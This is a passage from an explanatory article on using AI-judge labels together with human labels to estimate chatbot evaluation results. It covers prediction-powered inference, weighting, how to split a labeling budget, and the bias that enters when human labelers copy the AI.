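where *n* is the number of human labels and *N* the number of AI labels. Here it is about 2 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 1 point. With human labels alone, the developer would need 2,500 of them for the same precision, since yes-or-no answers split 50–50 have a variance of 0.25 and the differences have a variance of only about 0.15. If each judgement takes three minutes at $20 an hour, it costs $1, so the correction saves about $1,000 before the cost of the AI. The AI's labels alone would give a margin of only 0.3 points around the wrong answer.

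Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, confirmed this pattern on machine translation. They treated existing sets of human scores as the truth and repeatedly hid most of them. The 95% intervals based only on one AI judge's scores contained the true difference between two translation systems only about 30% of the time. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone. But with small human samples, the standard significance test could be overconfident.

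### When the correction saves less

The original formula can do worse than human labels alone if the AI is poor. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the AI's labels by a weight chosen from the data. The weight approaches zero if the AI's labels are uninformative. In the chatbot example, the best weight is about 0.7, which reduces the number of human labels needed from 1,500 to about 1,280.

With this weight, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between AI and human labels (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*). A correlation of 0.7 therefore saves about half of the human labels.

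This matters most when the developer is counting something rare. Suppose 5% of answers are harmful, and an AI catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The AI is right 94% of the time. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, to get a standard error of half a percentage point, the developer needs about 1,900 human labels with no AI, 2,240 with the original correction (18% more) and 1,260 with the best weight.

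Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, found that no method of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the AI judge is no more accurate than the model under test. In their experiments, savings were larger only when the best available models judged much weaker ones. The saving is therefore smallest for the newest models, which developers know least about.

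A high rate of agreement with people doesn't make an AI judge safe to use without correction. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and Model B gets the 80 plus 10 more. With the judge's answers as the key, A scores 95% and B scores 90%, so the better model ranks lower. This happens because a model loses a point each time it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong.

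In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) propose combining several imperfect AI measurements instead of using trusted human labels. They prove that this works under certain assumptions and support it with simulations. For overseeing AI, the main worry would be mistakes that the models share.

### Splitting the budget

AI labels are cheap but not free. At a cent each, labeling all 100,000 pairs would cost $1,000 and cancel the whole saving in the chatbot example. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to divide a budget. If people label a random share of the items that the AI labels, the best share is

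**√[(AI price / human price) × *D* / (*V* − *D*)]**

where *V* is the variance of the human labels and *D* is the average squared difference between human and AI labels, which for yes-or-no labels is the rate of disagreement. With *V* = 0.25, *D* = 0.15 and an AI price one-hundredth of the human price, the best share is about 12%. The developer could then reach a standard error of 1 point with about 13,250 AI labels and 1,620 human ones, for a total of $1,755. At a tenth of a cent per AI label, the share falls to 4% and the total to about $1,580.

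The researchers also vary the chance of human review from item to item, so that people see more of the items the AI is likely to get wrong. Every item keeps some chance of review, and the correction from an item with a 10% chance counts ten times. Confidence-based routing, by contrast, never sends people the items on which the AI is confident, so nobody can correct for the errors among them.

In one test, varying the chance of review from item to item took about 40% of the usual budget to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. But the expensive labels in that test came from a larger AI, not from people. In another test, where people labeled whether a document supported an answer, varying the chance of review added little to the benefit of reviewing a fixed share of items. The method depends on knowing where the AI is likely to be wrong, and the available confidence scores were far from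 perfect.

### What if the labelers copied the AI?

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Suppose labelers copy the AI judge on a random share *c* of the pairs. On those pairs the difference between human and AI labels is zero, so the average correction shrinks to (1 − *c*) of its proper size, and a share *c* of the AI's bias remains. In the chatbot example, where the true figure is 50% and the AI's is 55%, the developer would see the following:

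| Labels copied | Disagreement with the AI | Corrected estimate | Reported 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 15% | 50.0% | 48.0–52.0% |
| 20% | 12% | 51.0% | 49.2–52.8% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 52.5% | 51.1–53.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 55.0% | 54.7–55.3% |

The margin of error doesn't reflect the bias. It narrows as labelers copy the AI more often, because people and AI then seem to agree more. If labelers copy half the time, the interval excludes the true answer, and the developer would wrongly conclude that people prefer the new chatbot. The developer might also halve the next human sample, because the low disagreement makes about 750 labels seem sufficient.

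Averaging only the human labels wouldn't help, because the copied ones carry the same share of the bias. If half the human labels are copied, the estimate stays 2.5 points too high however many the developer buys. About 240 independent labels would give a smaller typical error than a set of any size in which half are copied.

If labelers use a different chatbot from the one the developer is correcting, the remaining bias depends on how many errors the two chatbots share.

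### Paying for supervision

About 220 independent labels are as accurate as 1,500 half-copied ones, so a developer who would otherwise get half-copied labels for $1 each could pay up to $6.80 for each independent one. The extra money could pay for supervision. Suppose a supervisor paid $50 an hour watches five labelers at a time in a room without phones or chatbots. The 1,500 labels take 75 hours of labeling, and therefore 15 hours of supervision, which would add $750, or 50 cents per label, plus the cost of the room.

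The same supervision would cost $500,000 for a million training labels and would probably be poor value. When Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers, those trained on $29 worth of AI labels did at least as well as those trained on 530 human labels, which cost $44. But human labels for 530 randomly chosen items could be used to measure an AI's bias with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points if people and the AI disagreed on 15% of items. Unassisted labels are therefore worth most where a developer needs only a few, as in answer keys and samples for correcting AI labels.

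Whether a vendor can guarantee unassisted work without such supervision is an open question. Zhang and colleagues' scoring method could help, but they expect that it may need many items with known answers to catch people who blend an AI's answers with their own. A guarantee wouldn't have to be perfect. If 16% of labels were copies, the bias in the chatbot example would be 0.8 points, slightly less than the standard error. A similar share of Prolific workers apparently used AI for summaries despite being asked not to and facing a technical barrier.

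A developer could test whether a vendor's labelers copy the AI by having them label one random sample and supervised labelers label another, then comparing how often each group disagrees with the AI. With 300 labels from each group, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting copying on half the items, as long as the groups were otherwise similar. To have the same chance of detecting copying on 20% of items, the developer would need about 2,000 labels from each group. Those labels would cost at least $4,000, while having supervised labelers label all 1,500 pairs would cost about $2,250.
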